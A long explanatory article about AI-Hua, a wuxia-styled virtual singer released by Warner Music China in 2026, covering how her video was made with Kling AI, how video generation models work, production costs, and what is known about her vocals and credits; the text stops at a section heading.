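# AI-Hua, the AI singer released by Warner Music China and made with Kling AI

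## What did Warner Music China release, and was AI-Hua its first virtual artist?

AI-Hua (吴爱花, also written Wu Aihua or Wu AI-Hua) is a virtual singer created by the Chinese director Wu Zhiqi. Warner Music China released her first single on 12 January 2026, along with a martial-arts music video with AI-generated images. The song and video are both named after her. The capital letters in the English spelling of her name play on the abbreviation AI and 爱 (*ai*), the Chinese word for "love".

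A virtual artist is a performer presented to the public as a character with no human body, however the character was made. AI-Hua is one, and she also belongs to a newer and smaller group, AI singers, whose image, voice or both come largely from generative AI models. Her costume and setting come from wuxia, the Chinese genre of martial-arts heroes, which audiences abroad know mainly through Hong Kong films. Some coverage has also called her a first, for China or for Warner, but that claim is much less certain.

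### From a test clip to a single

AI-Hua began as a test of 10 to 20 seconds. Wu Zhiqi told the newspaper China Daily that he first treated her as a "touchstone" for trying out an idea (Chen, 2026, *Building an AI idol*). The demo went up in September 2025 on RedNote, a Chinese photo and short-video app known in China as Xiaohongshu, and he received many messages asking him to build out her world. He said that the character was ready early but he kept revising, and that lengthening such a piece by even half a minute takes far more work than people think. The finished video had to hold an audience for more than three minutes.

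China Daily's *Building an AI idol* (2026), a bilingual edition of the same article, dates the official video to 12 January 2026. The audio came out at the same time on what the newspaper calls major global streaming platforms. It names only NetEase Cloud Music, a Chinese service, where the song drew "999+" comments on the first day. 王 (2026) writes in *当AI偷走声音，音乐作品版权如何保护？*, a magazine article on AI and music copyright, that the early excitement was on RedNote and Bilibili, a Chinese video site with a young audience. AI-Hua also has an Instagram account, and Bandwagon's *Warner Music China launches AI virtual singer Wu Aihua* reproduced two of its posts for readers elsewhere in Asia. By mid-February the video had more than 10 million views across platforms.

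Warner Music China announced its collaboration with Wu Zhiqi in the same month as the release. The company promised to use its global resources for AI-Hua's "multilingual music creation, international distribution, and cross-cultural collaborations". It also spoke of helping her build "a distinctive aesthetic and value system within global youth culture", a less specific goal. The statement, as quoted by China Daily, doesn't give any dates or say how many songs are planned.

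Wu Zhiqi told Chen that he was experimenting with a track that combines Hakka, a Chinese language spoken mostly in the south, with Spanish, and that he was also considering African languages. He wants AI-Hua to acquire friends and enemies, and to appear in music, animation and other visual stories. The trade calls this a character IP, meaning a fictional character that its owner treats as property and can license for songs, videos, goods and advertising. At the time of the interview these were plans and experiments, and the Hakka track was going badly.

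The character of AI-Hua came to Warner from outside, although Bandwagon's description of her as a singer developed in collaboration with Wu Zhiqi could suggest that the label helped to invent her. The RedNote demo came out about four months before the single, and it already had people asking for more. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Months after its AI virtual singer Wu AI-Hua went viral*, Warner's own promotional artwork presented her as joining the label, much as a human singer with a following might. Warner may well have shaped the finished recording.

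### The people and companies involved

Warner Music China is the Chinese branch of Warner Music Group, which is one of the three major record companies, with Universal and Sony. (王 names the releasing company as Warner Music Beijing; English-language coverage uses the national name.)

Wu Zhiqi (吴志气, sometimes written Wu Zhi-Chi in English) is a director and new media artist. He trained in graphic design, is deeply interested in several kinds of music, and sees AI as an extension of his taste. "AI isn't magic," he told Chen, adding that nothing works without judgment and knowledge. He gave the character his own surname and is credited on the single as composer, lyricist and producer, alongside arrangers, a vocal producer and a mixer.

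Kuaishou is a Chinese company whose main business is an app for posting and watching short videos. It reported an average of 410 million daily users across 2025. In June 2024 it launched Kling AI, a service that generates video and images. Kling uses a video generation model, an AI model that produces short clips from text, images or other clips. A user types a description or supplies a picture and gets back a few seconds of footage. Kling is well known among people who make AI video, but it accounted for only 0.7 percent of Kuaishou's 2025 revenue, according to Caixin Global's *Kuaishou Ramps Up AI Commercialization as Kling Revenue Hits $150 Million* (2026).

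### What a viewer sees and hears

AI-Hua wears a white Chinese kung fu suit, has a sharp, resolute face and stands very straight. "I never wanted her to be soft or conventionally beautiful," Wu Zhiqi told China Daily, describing her as rigid, restrained and tough. AI-Hua looks like an actress in a film shot on a studio stage fifty years ago, without the glossy skin, neon light and near-future costumes of many virtual performers.

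The period is that of Hong Kong wuxia cinema from the 1960s to the 1980s. 王 compares the texture of the images to the films of Shaw Brothers, a Hong Kong studio that made many martial-arts films in those decades, often on indoor sets with painted backdrops. The video copies the limits of that method as well as its style. It has soft focus, hazy light and visible grain, and its hand-drawn mountains and pavilion outlines stand under a pale pink evening sky. Large parts of the frame are left empty, a practice Chinese painters call *liubai* ("leaving blank"), which lets viewers imagine the rest.

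The fighting consists more of poses than of long exchanges of blows. AI-Hua strikes, holds the position for a moment and moves to the next one, and the pauses contribute as much to the effect as the movement. Wu Zhiqi named Jackie Chan, Donnie Yen and Bruce Lee as models, along with the Japanese animated series *Dragon Ball*, which often focuses on a fighter's stance before the blow. He also told Chen that "current AI models still struggle with complex fight choreography," so the poses were partly a way around that weakness, though a viewer who knows the old films can easily take them for homage.

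In its captions, China Daily singles out the tiger claws, a stock motif of kung fu films, as the comic touch in an otherwise respectful tribute. Wu Zhiqi counts Stephen Chow as a key influence on how he holds an audience's attention. Chow, a Hong Kong actor and director, made his name with comedies, including *Kung Fu Hustle*, that mock martial-arts heroics with affection.

AI-Hua then raps in English, beginning with "I don't claim a crown, I just guard my skin". The Chinese version that 王 prints beside this line is much looser and grander. In it, she disclaims empty fame and vows to keep up the character of the Wu family, which turns a rapper's boast into something close to a wuxia heroine's oath to defend the honour of her house.

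The backing track mixes electronic dance music and hip-hop with traditional Chinese instruments. Wu Zhiqi told China Daily that he chose English vocals because Chinese ones would have fitted too smoothly with images that already evoke their period so strongly. "If the sound also stays where people expect it to," he said, "there's no contrast." English also suits Warner's plans to sell the song abroad, although Wu gave only the artistic reason.

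### How firmly Kling's part is documented

The best evidence that Kling was used is the official description of the debut video, which credits Wu Zhiqi as a "Kling AI Creator". Music Business Worldwide reported this credit in June 2026. Its subheading states that Kling generated the visuals, while the article says that they "appear to have been produced" with it. The article's wording is closer to what the credit supports.

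The title may mean only that Wu Zhiqi makes work with Kling, or it may also indicate some standing with the company, since makers of creative software often recruit skilled users to show off their products. Because the title describes a person, it does not show how many of the shots came from Kling or whether other tools contributed. Wu Zhiqi's published remarks to China Daily do not settle this either, because he refers to "AI models" without naming any.

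The announcement that China Daily quotes names Wu Zhiqi as Warner's partner. Chinese trade coverage has described a collaboration between Warner and Kling, but a director can subscribe to a video service and deliver the result to a record label without the two companies working together. It is therefore reasonable to say that Wu Zhiqi made the video with Kling AI, and to treat a partnership between the companies as unproven until one of them sets out its terms.

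### Four ways to make a virtual artist

Two virtual artists can look similar but be made by methods that have almost nothing in common. A claim that is true of one method is often false of another, so the method matters when describing AI-Hua.

Singing voice synthesis, the method with the longest history in pop music, begins with a recorded voice library. A company records a performer singing a long list of syllables, usually at several pitches, and engineers cut the recordings into fragments that cover the ways one sound can run into the next. A songwriter enters a melody and lyrics, and the software picks out the fragments it needs, shifts them to the right notes and smooths over the joins. The famous example is Hatsune Miku, which the Japanese company Crypton Future Media released in 2007. Her library came from the voice actress Saki Fujita, and her songs come from the many people who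 bought the software. Luo Tianyi, whose library was recorded by the voice actress Shan Xin, has played a similar role in Chinese since 2012. Newer programs of this type replace the fragments with an AI model of the singer's voice, but a person still decides every note and word. Illustrators and animators create the visuals separately.

Motion capture requires a living performer throughout. Sensors or cameras record the performer's body and face, and software transfers the movements to a digital figure, which the audience sees move a fraction of a second later. The performer can also talk and sing through the character, so it can answer fans during a livestream. Dream Maker, a Chinese agency that signed a partnership with Warner Music China in June 2026, uses this method. Its best-known performer is KONG. The agency told Music Business Worldwide that each of its virtual artists has its own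 human performer. It also says it has developed more than 3,000 virtual singers. If both claims are true, a very large number of people have performed as its characters.

A third approach pairs a digital figure with a human singer's studio recording. Artists build the figure on a computer, animators move it, and engineers process the voice as much as the project needs, and none of this has to happen live. K/DA, a pop group of characters from the video game *League of Legends*, is one example. Music Business Worldwide's *This virtual artist just inked a major record deal in China* describes the group as "voiced by humans, but fronted by avatars".

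K/DA is a safer example than Noonoouri of a virtual act with a designed image and a human voice. Warner signed Noonoouri, a virtual singer, in September 2023. She is a doll-like fashion figure whom the German designer Joerg Zuber had introduced on Instagram several years earlier, so her image is plainly a design, but it is unclear how her voice was made. She belongs with K/DA if a singer recorded the part and engineers then altered it, but she is partway to being an AI singer if an AI model did most of the singing.

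The most recent method is to generate both the image and the sound. The maker gives a model a description or some reference pictures, and the model produces the video directly, one clip at a time, without anyone building a figure in advance. A song generator, such as the one from the American company Suno, can turn a text prompt into a complete recording with vocals. This saves the labour of modelling and animation but makes it harder to keep the character consistent. That is rarely a problem with the older methods, because Hatsune Miku's voice library and KONG's digital body are files that stay the same. Without such a file, the maker of a generated character has to get the model to reproduce the same face and clothes in each new clip.

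AI-Hua's image is AI-generated. China Daily's *Turning to AI for inspiration* (2026) also describes Yuri as an "artificial intelligence-generated artist" and reports that Yuri drew thousands of people to a concert in Shanghai in September 2026.

It is less clear how AI-Hua's voice was made. Dao Insights' *Warner Music's Wu Ai Hua signals China's next wave* discusses her as part of a shift from "pre-built voice banks" to vocals that labels can generate quickly. That is hard to reconcile with China Daily's report that the recording used "synthesizer-based technology", followed by extensive manual editing by a human vocal producer. The quoted phrase is vague, but it fits singing voice synthesis at least as well as a song generator. If it does mean voice synthesis, AI-Hua's sound has more in common with Hatsune Miku's than her face would suggest. She is an AI singer only because of her image,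 and calling her fully generated would go beyond what Wu Zhiqi and Warner have disclosed.

### Which "first" holds up

The broadest claim about AI-Hua, that she is China's first virtual idol, cannot be true, because Luo Tianyi had been singing in Chinese for more than thirteen years when AI-Hua's single came out. Dao Insights wrote that AI-Hua "is being billed as China's first virtual idol", without saying by whom, and the same article mentions China's "long-running virtual singer ecosystem". The parts of Warner's statement that China Daily and Music Business Worldwide quote do not make this claim.

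AI-Hua was not Warner's first virtual artist. In 2021, Whet Records, a dance label that Warner Music Group had founded in China that April, signed a character called Ha Jiang. She was a fashion influencer with more than 100,000 followers, and the city of Shanghai had once hired her to promote safe driving. Whet announced her alongside five human acts, including the Chinese dance music veteran Mickey Zhang. Jon Serbin, who ran both Whet and Warner Music Greater China, told Music Business Worldwide that she was "our first 'virtual idol' signing" and that no major record company in Asia had made such a deal before. He planned to pair her with songwriters and producers, and suggested a duet with a human label mate.

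Ha Jiang also contradicts a later version of the claim, in which 王 calls Noonoouri Warner's first virtual singer, two years after the Whet deal. It would be a weak defence to say that Ha Jiang was a model with a recording contract and Noonoouri a singer from the start, since both came to music from fashion, and Serbin described the Whet signing as the start of a proper campaign, not a novelty.

AI-Hua was only technically the first virtual artist from Warner's Chinese operation, because Ha Jiang was already on Whet. Whet was a separate label, but it operated in China and answered to the same chief executive as the rest of Warner's business in the region. Noonoouri, another earlier virtual artist, doesn't count here because she signed with Warner's German-based branch.

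Warner did present the two characters differently. In 2021 Serbin said that people in the business typically did not talk about the teams behind virtual idols and always discussed the idols as real personalities. Warner's announcement of AI-Hua named the creator, Wu Zhiqi, who has spoken at length about how he works. Generative AI is probably part of the reason for the change. When a label says that a performer was made with an AI model, listeners want to know what the humans did, and Warner can point to a director with a recognizable style.

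AI-Hua's video was not the first of its kind either, because the Chinese-Canadian singer Kelly Yu had already worked with a company called CreateAI on a video for her song "Werewolf". According to Marketing-Interactive's *Chinese singer Kelly Yu revolutionises music video production with Gen AI*, the press release called it the first video by a major recording artist to use generative AI from concept to completion. The makers of smaller AI videos might well dispute that claim. Yu is human, so her video has no bearing on whether AI-Hua was the first AI singer.

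AI-Hua appears to be the first performer on Warner Music China's roster whose image comes from generative AI, though not its first virtual artist. Ha Jiang's career began in 2021 or earlier, before video generation models could produce usable footage of a consistent character. The performers at Dream Maker arrived after AI-Hua and are played by people. The claim is less certain for Warner as a whole, because Noonoouri's voice might qualify her as an AI singer under a broad definition. Dao Insights describes AI-Hua as Warner's "first big push into AI artists", which is fair if it means the first large effort rather than the first of any size.

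## How was the music video made with Kling AI?

Wu Zhiqi told China Daily much more about AI-Hua's poses and character than about his software, so this account of how he made the video also relies on what Kuaishou has published about Kling. The company has explained in fair detail how its model turns a prompt into a clip, but it has published much less about how often clips turn out badly, which matters at least as much to a director who needs more than three minutes of usable footage.

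### From noise to a few seconds of footage

A video generation model starts with random noise, like the static on an old television, and removes it in steps until a short clip is left. *Kling-Omni Technical Report* (2025), by Kuaishou's Kling Team, describes its version of this process for the model the company offers as O1.

Raw video is too large to process directly. A five-second full HD clip at 24 frames a second has 120 frames and about 750 million colour values. Engineers therefore train a separate network, a variational autoencoder, to compress video into a much smaller block of numbers and turn that block back into pictures with little visible loss. Wan 2.1 and HunyuanVideo, two Chinese models that anyone can download, shrink each frame's height and width eightfold and the number of frames about fourfold, then keep 16 numbers for each remaining point. This reduces the 750 million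 values to about 16 million. Kling also uses a variational autoencoder, but its ratios may be different.

The model learns to remove noise from damaged copies of real videos. In one common version of the method, engineers take a compressed clip *z*, draw random noise *ε* of the same size, and mix the two:

*z*ₜ = (1 − *t*) · *z* + *t* · *ε*

The clip is intact at *t* = 0 and entirely noise at *t* = 1. The model receives the mixture, the value of *t* and a description of the clip, and predicts *ε* − *z*, the direction from the clip to the noise. To make a new video, the software draws new noise, sets *t* to 1 and takes small steps opposite to the predicted direction until *t* reaches 0. The autoencoder then turns the result into frames. Because the noise is random, the same prompt gives a different clip each time, and users usually make several and keep the best.

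The network that makes these predictions is a transformer, the same broad type used in chatbots. It divides the compressed video into small patches and uses an operation called attention to give each patch information from the others. A patch of AI-Hua's sleeve near the end of a clip can take its colour and folds from a patch near the beginning, so her clothes tend to look consistent within a clip. With full attention, computation grows with the square of the number of patches, which is one reason clips are short.

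Kling converts words, reference pictures and video into the same kind of numerical unit and processes them together, so a photograph of a face can directly influence every frame. Text alone is a much weaker guide, because a description such as "a young woman in a white kung fu suit with a resolute face" fits thousands of possible women.

Before this step, a language model called the Prompt Enhancer rewrites the user's request to resemble the descriptions Kling was trained on. The Kling Team reports that this gives more detail and movement. It may also make an unusual request more like the average of the training data, which could be a problem for a director who wants painted mountains and the grain of a fifty-year-old film. After this step, a super-resolution model enlarges the clip and fills in fine texture. It uses the reference pictures again so that it doesn't change the skin or fabric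 as it sharpens them.

The full model was originally slow because it needed 150 passes through the network to generate a single clip. Kuaishou cut this to 10 by training a faster copy to imitate its results. The team also showed human evaluators several clips made from the same request and trained the model to produce clips like the ones the evaluators preferred, with attention to movement and intact images. Using fewer passes reduces the computation needed for each attempt, which helps a director working on a long video, who needs a great many attempts.

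### Why three minutes is so much harder than fifteen seconds

O1 generates clips of 3 to 10 seconds, so a three-minute video needs at least 18 of them. The model starts each clip from new noise, so clips that look good on their own may not match. For example, AI-Hua's jaw may be a little wider in the second clip, or her collar may fasten on the other side.

The number of pairs of clips that have to match helps explain Wu Zhiqi's remark about the extra work in another half-minute. A 15-second test made of three clips has three such pairs, while 36 clips have 630. Adding six more clips, or 30 seconds, brings the total to 861. The number of pairs grows much faster than the running time, though not exponentially.

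Subject consistency means keeping a character's face, body and clothes the same from one generated clip to the next. Kling's main tool for this is the subject library, called the element library in the English version. Kling AI's *KLING VIDEO O1 User Guide* (2025) tells users to build an element from up to four pictures showing a character or object from different angles. They can then include up to seven pictures or elements in one request, so a user could combine AI-Hua with a particular courtyard and sword.

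Several reference pictures work better than one because a single front view doesn't show the profile, so the model may generate a different one each time. According to the Kling Team, pictures with different expressions, poses and lighting give the model a more stable representation of the subject. They also let the director check each clip against one set of pictures, so 36 clips take 36 checks instead of the 630 needed to compare every pair.

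The library is still less reliable than a fixed digital body like KONG's, because the model redraws AI-Hua from the pictures in every clip and can get her wrong.

With start and end frames, the user supplies the first picture of a clip, and optionally the last, and the model generates the movement between them. The last frame of one clip can also be the first frame of the next, which lets a continuous movement run past the time limit, although a small fault in the shared frame carries over into the next clip. This is less useful when the video cuts from AI-Hua's face to a wide shot of the courtyard, because the two shots have no frame in common and the director has to rely on the library.

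The clips also have to fit the music. At 120 beats per minute, a bar of four beats lasts two seconds, so a five-second clip ends in the middle of the third bar. An editor might keep only four seconds, or look for a moment in the clip when AI-Hua's fist lands on the beat. Even one extra frame in each of 45 clips would make the last cut almost two seconds late.

### What Kling 2.5 Turbo and O1 each offered

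A Chinese trade article links two versions of Kling to the video, 2.5 Turbo and O1. The article reads as promotion for Kling, so its account of the tools deserves some caution, although the release dates make it plausible.

Kuaishou launched Kling 2.5 Turbo on 23 September 2025. Its announcement, *Kling AI Launches 2.5 Turbo Video Model* (2025), emphasized better results from text prompts and single pictures, at a lower price. This mainly helped a director make good individual shots, because he could make a still of AI-Hua, animate it, and afford to try again. Wu Zhiqi's RedNote demo is also from September, so unless he posted it in the last week of the month, he must have made it with an older version or another tool.

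O1 followed on 1 December, six weeks before Warner released the finished video. It combined the subject library, start and end frames, and the editing of existing footage. A user could upload a clip and type an instruction to change the heroine's outfit, remove a passer-by or turn day into dusk. This would be useful late in production, because a director could fix a wrong collar without losing a good movement. Judging only by the dates, if Wu Zhiqi used both versions, 2.5 Turbo was probably available for most of the work, and O1 arrived in time for repairs and for the shots that matched worst.

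The trade article also repeats Kuaishou's claim that O1 "completely" solved the problem of consistency. Kuaishou (2025) had said at the launch that O1 "definitively resolves" it, and Kling AI's guide has the heading "Video Consistency Now Resolved". The wording is so similar that the article adds little independent evidence for the claim.

To test O1, Kuaishou's Kling Team compiled more than 500 test cases and asked experts and professional annotators to compare clips side by side without knowing which model had made them. On tasks with reference pictures, O1 won 62 percent of comparisons against Google's Veo 3.1, tied 32 percent and lost 6 percent. The Decoder's *Kling's Video O1 launches as the first all-in-one video model* reports these figures and notes that nobody outside the company had verified them.

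Kuaishou's chart also gives a "win/loss ratio" of 247 percent, although 62 percent wins divided by 6 percent losses is more than ten. The figure makes sense if ties count as both wins and losses, since 94 divided by 38 is about 2.47. The Decoder misreported this ratio for the second test, against the American video tool Runway Aleph, writing that evaluators preferred O1 "in 230 percent of cases". O1 won 61 percent of those comparisons. These are strong results if the test was fair, but a model can score higher than its rivals on consistency and still make mistakes that a director has to throw away.

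A more direct measurement comes from *Towards Subject Consistency over Dynamic Subject Sets in Video Generation*, by Zhang, Zhu and Chen (2026) of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Their software follows every person or object it can track through a clip, including those that enter late, and records an event when a subject suddenly appears, vanishes or changes shape or identity. To test it, they made artificial videos of moving geometric shapes and introduced faults into a known share of the shapes, for instance by turning a circle into a star for eight frames. The measured share of faulty subjects followed the true share almost exactly, while an older, widely used consistency score barely changed.

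In a later test of Kling 3.0, which is newer than O1, about 14 percent of tracked subjects had at least one such event in five-second clips, and about 17 percent did in 15-second clips. Two other leading commercial models, MiniMax H3 and Seedance 2.0, had similar rates, while five open models ranged from 19 to 36 percent on the five-second clips. Suppose a music video has 45 five-second clips with one tracked figure in each. At Kling 3.0's rate, about six clips would contain a fault before anyone discarded the bad takes.

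The study measures what happens within a single clip, so it doesn't show whether AI-Hua would look the same in two separate clips made with the subject library. Its subjects also include minor figures and objects that a viewer might never look at. Still, a later version of the same product loses track of about one subject in seven within five seconds, which makes "completely solved" hard to defend.

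### A fight made of poses

About ten weeks after O1's launch, China Daily published Wu Zhiqi's complaint about fight choreography, which is a separate problem from consistency. A model could give AI-Hua the same face in every shot and still show her fist passing through an opponent's shoulder.

Fights are difficult to generate because arms and legs cross and hide one another, and the model has to identify which limb belongs to whom when they separate. The movement is also fast, so neighbouring frames differ greatly. When a blow lands, the opponent's head should turn at the right moment and in the right direction. Viewers can overlook slightly odd movement in dancers, but they notice immediately when a punch has no effect.

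Kling's training data may add to the difficulty. The Kling Team filters out clips with blur, jitter and abrupt changes of shot, all of which are common in filmed fights. It also removes clips in which too little happens, so the selection doesn't simply favour calm footage. Even so, clean examples of two people exchanging blows may well be scarce.

Instead of a realistic fight, Wu Zhiqi used what China Daily calls "pose-based action logic". "If you push too hard, the emotion collapses," he told the newspaper. Each strike becomes a pose, and each pose becomes a frame in a storyboard, the sequence of drawings or stills a director uses to plan a film. The movement still feels continuous.

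The method makes the model's task easier. A pose is a single picture, so a director can generate dozens, reject the ones with a bent wrist and keep one that looks like a Shaw Brothers heroine. The model then only has to generate a short movement into that pose. The pause after each strike gives viewers a clear look at a face the director has already approved, and it is a convenient place to cut on the beat.

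Kling's start and end frames suit this way of working well, since a director could supply one pose as the first frame and the next pose as the last. Wu Zhiqi didn't tell China Daily that he did this, and he could have animated each pose separately. He also didn't mention another option in O1, which lets a user upload a few seconds of a real person moving and apply the movement to a character in a picture. Filming a trained martial artist for this would have brought the production closer to motion capture.

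Poses suit a lone heroine demonstrating her skill and a song of a little over three minutes. But the difficulty that Wu Zhiqi avoided will come back once one of AI-Hua's planned enemies has to block, fall and get up again.

### What the clips might cost

Warner and Wu Zhiqi have not disclosed AI-Hua's budget. The rough calculation below uses Kling's published prices and assumed numbers, so it is an illustration, not an estimate of what Wu Zhiqi spent.

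If a video lasts 180 seconds and its maker generates five-second clips, keeping four seconds of each after trimming them to the music, the video needs 45 usable clips. O1 costs 8 credits per second at 1080p when the user doesn't upload a reference video, so one attempt costs 40 credits. Kling AI's *Kling 3.0 Credit Cost* (2026) lists prices, as of July 2026, from $0.62 per 100 credits on the largest plan to $1.33 on the smallest paid one. The number of attempts per usable clip is the most uncertain figure, and the table shows three possibilities.

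| Attempts per usable clip | Clips generated | Credits | Cost at $0.62 per 100 | Cost at $1.33 per 100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 135 | 5,400 | $33 | $72 |
| 10 | 450 | 18,000 | $112 | $239 |
| 30 | 1,350 | 54,000 | $335 | $718 |

The smallest plan includes only 660 credits a month, so in practice nobody would use it to buy 18,000. The largest plan provides 26,000 credits for $159.99 a month after an introductory discount, which is more than enough for the middle row. Kling's free plan would not suit a record label because it excludes commercial use.

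Even 30 attempts per clip cost less than many people would expect. The time required is likely to be a bigger burden than the money. If writing a prompt, waiting for the result and judging it take ten minutes, 450 attempts take 75 hours, not counting work on the storyboard, still pictures, editing and song. Kling AI advises customers to budget for retries and rounds of review.

Creators of other Chinese AI singers have given figures that include more of this work. The music trade outlet 音乐先声, in *当AI音乐进入“无限供给”时代，虚拟歌手的下一场竞赛开始了* (2026), interviewed Wang Yue, who created the virtual singer Ailee. He put the production cost of a complete work at about 10,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 at seven yuan to the dollar), while a basic AI video costs a few hundred yuan. Wang deliberately spends more because he thinks a higher standard is hard for others to copy. He therefore has some reason to mention a high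 figure, though 10,000 yuan is still modest for a finished song and video.

By these numbers, the clip fees in the middle row would be 8 to 17 percent of the cost of one Ailee production. The comparison is rough because Wang doesn't break down his costs and may use other services.

AI has also created some expenses. Cheng Hailin, who makes songs for a virtual group of villagers from northwestern China, told 音乐先声 that AI had greatly reduced the cost of a demo. But he used to be able to put a song online with just one picture and the lyrics. Now that short videos and virtual singers are the main way to promote songs, he has to pay for characters, music videos and a steady supply of new material.

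Estimates of what filmed music videos cost are less reliable than they look. *AutoMV* (Tang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) compares its automatic system with human productions that cost at least $10,000 and take weeks. It takes those figures from a study of collaborations in the music industry and a book on music production, neither of which is mainly about film crews. The Centre for Digital Music at Queen Mary University of London, where some of the researchers work, puts the saving higher, at "tens of thousands of pounds". The cost of filming could range from almost nothing for a singer in a car park with a borrowed camera to that much or far more for a martial-arts video with sets, costumes, wires and trained fighters.

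### How much of the work software can take over

The creator of Lil Wukong, a rapping version of the Monkey King from the Chinese novel *Journey to the West*, still assembles his videos largely by hand. He goes by SP and has a background in mixing and music production. He first generates still pictures, then turns them into video, chooses the shots, corrects the images and matches the lips to the words. He told 音乐先声 in September 2026 that no workflow can yet do all of this fully automatically, and that the video takes more effort than any other part of a release.

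SP can finish a work in a week or two if it only has to be complete. A work that satisfies him can take indefinitely longer, because whenever a new model comes out, he is tempted to redo videos for songs he finished long ago. This sounds very similar to Wu Zhiqi's habit of revising AI-Hua after she was supposedly ready.

AutoMV, a research system from several Chinese and British universities, automates most of the steps that SP does himself. The user supplies a song, and software separates the vocals from the backing, transcribes the lyrics with their timings and divides the song into verses, choruses and other parts. A language model then splits the song into segments of 3 to 15 seconds, plans what happens in each and writes a description of every character. It also rounds each cut to the nearest frame so that small timing errors don't build up.

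In AutoMV, a second language model writes the instructions for each shot and requests a still picture to start it from. AutoMV sends both to one of two video generation models, depending on whether the shot needs to show singing. Another model, the verifier, checks up to three candidate clips for impossible anatomy and departures from the script, and keeps the best. AutoMV does not use Kling, but its "character bank" serves much the same purpose as Kling's subject library. The bank stores written descriptions of hair, face, age and clothing, which AutoMV inserts into every relevant prompt.

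Tang and colleagues tested AutoMV on 30 professionally released songs in English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Musicians, directors and people from record companies scored the videos from 1 to 5 on twelve criteria. AutoMV averaged 2.42, compared with 2.90 for the original human-made videos. Two commercial services, OpenArt and Revid.ai, averaged 1.45 and 1.06 without human editing. AutoMV took about 30 minutes and cost about $10 to $20 per song.

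These averages understate the gap between AutoMV and the human directors. One of the twelve criteria, worth a tenth of the total, was "AI novelty", on which the human videos naturally did badly, scoring 1.05 against AutoMV's 1.83. Without that criterion, the averages are about 3.10 for the human videos and 2.48 for AutoMV. The largest difference was in physical realism, where the human videos scored 4.14 and AutoMV 2.95, which fits Wu Zhiqi's experience with fights.

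The researchers also removed parts of the system to find out what each contributed. Without the character bank, the score for character consistency fell from 3.07 to 1.22, and experts noticed faces and clothes changing between shots. This is good evidence that a long video needs a shared record of its characters, even one written only in words. Removing the verifier did less damage, lowering the overall score from 2.42 to 2.08.

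Automatic checks can misjudge videos, which helps to explain why SP and Wu Zhiqi still choose their own shots. Tang and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, the Google model that AutoMV uses as its verifier, to judge the finished videos. It gave Revid.ai's videos 4.28 out of 5 for post-production, which covers the continuity of shots and their fit with the music, while the human experts gave them 1.03. Newer models may well be better judges, but a system that selects its own footage can still choose poor shots if its verifier misjudges them.

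### What Kling has added since AI-Hua's debut

Kuaishou has released two major versions of Kling since January 2026, and both reduce the amount of assembly. It released an earlier version, Kling 2.6, two days after O1. Kuaishou's *Kling AI Launches Video 2.6 Model with "Simultaneous Audio-Visual Generation" Capability* (2025) presents that version as a way to generate sound and picture together, including singing and rap. This mattered little for AI-Hua's video because her recording was a separate production.

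Kling 3.0 came out in February 2026 and raised the maximum clip length from 10 to 15 seconds. According to Kling AI's *Kling VIDEO 3.0 Model User Guide* (2026), users can fix a clip's first frame and attach a character from the library, which version 2.6 did not allow together. They can also describe several shots in one request, each with its own length and camera angle, and get them back edited together. Kling AI's *Everything You Need to Know About Kling VIDEO 3.0 Omni* (2026) gives a maximum of six cuts per generation. The Omni version, which succeeded O1, can build a character from a video of 3 to 8 seconds or from still pictures.

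Silent 1080p video still uses 8 credits per second in Kling 3.0, so the calculation above still applies. Kuaishou later added a 4K mode that uses 30 credits per second. In that mode, the middle row of the table would need 67,500 credits, or about $419 at the lowest rate. The extra sharpness might be unwelcome in a video whose style depends on haze and film grain.

Kuaishou announced Kling 4.0 on 27 September 2026, according to *Kling 4.0*, a product page from Morphic, which resells access to the model. Clips can now last 30 seconds. Kling AI's *m1 clip*, a page for a music-video template, also lists up to 15 reference items and up to 10 keyframes, pictures that the user places at chosen moments in the clip. According to the same page, users can extend a video to two minutes in several passes, although Morphic describes this function as "coming soon".

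A three-minute video would need six maximum-length clips from Kling 4.0, compared with 18 from O1. Few music videos consist of six long takes, so the actual reduction in clips depends on how well the model places cuts inside a clip. A maker who dislikes one second of a 30-second clip may also have to pay to generate the whole clip again, or repair it with the editing tools.

The keyframes are probably the more useful change for AI-Hua. O1 accepted one picture at the start of a clip and another at the end, so a sequence of ten poses needed nine clips, which then had to be joined. In Kling 4.0, a director can place all ten poses in one take and time them to the music. The model still has to generate the movement between poses, and an opponent who hits back would still be harder to animate.

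## Whose voice is on the song, and who wrote it?

Music Business Worldwide's summary of the credits lists Wu Zhiqi as writer and producer but no singer, and it doesn't name the arrangers, vocal producer or mixer. The trade outlet may have left the singer out, or there may have been no singer to include. Warner and Wu Zhiqi have disclosed little else about the vocal, and some of the coverage is easy to misread.

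### What is known about the recording

"Synthesizer-based technology" is still the most specific public description of the voice. China Daily uses the phrase in its own prose, not in a quotation from Wu Zhiqi, so a reporter or translator may have chosen it. Singing voice synthesis is usually called *gesheng hecheng* in Chinese, which someone working quickly could translate as "synthesizer", though other readings are possible.

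Bandwagon says AI-Hua is "not fully synthetic" because human producers edited her vocals by hand, and Music Business Worldwide then cites this as a sign that her voice "isn't entirely machine-made". The reports are good evidence that people worked on the vocal, but they don't show that anyone sang it. A producer could edit a Hatsune Miku vocal extensively without adding any human singing.

No one has disclosed which software produced the voice, whose recordings trained it, or whether a song generator supplied any of the music or lyrics. The writing credits don't settle the last question, because a person can sign as composer whether they worked out the melody at a piano or asked Suno for forty versions and kept one. Warner made a deal with Suno in November 2025, two months before the single, but that doesn't establish what Wu Zhiqi used. The lyrics are also inconclusive. "I just guard my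 skin" is odd English, but it could be a loose translation, a language model's suggestion or a line he liked.

王, writing in July 2026, attributes much more of the song to AI, praising its polished "AI singing" and taking the song as a sign that AI can now handle central tasks such as lyrics and arrangement. In support, 王 cites Da Dong, who works at the content centre of the Chinese company Taihe Music. Da Dong admired the feel of the backing track and the delivery of the rap, and said that a rap producer might once have needed days of trying out arrangements to get a decent one. This is an experienced listener's opinion of the song's quality. 王 doesn't support the claim about AI's role by naming a tool or citing a statement from Wu Zhiqi, and since the credits include arrangers, people probably did at least some of that work.

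The claim about Yuri, another popular Chinese AI singer, is much more explicit. Feng Yong (2026) states in *AI正在把「造艺人」变成一场大众游戏*, an article on the business of AI performers, that AI did all the composing, arranging and singing on her first release, "SURREAL". Chinese articles often mention Yuri and AI-Hua together, so readers could easily assume the same is true of AI-Hua.

### Three routes to a synthetic vocal

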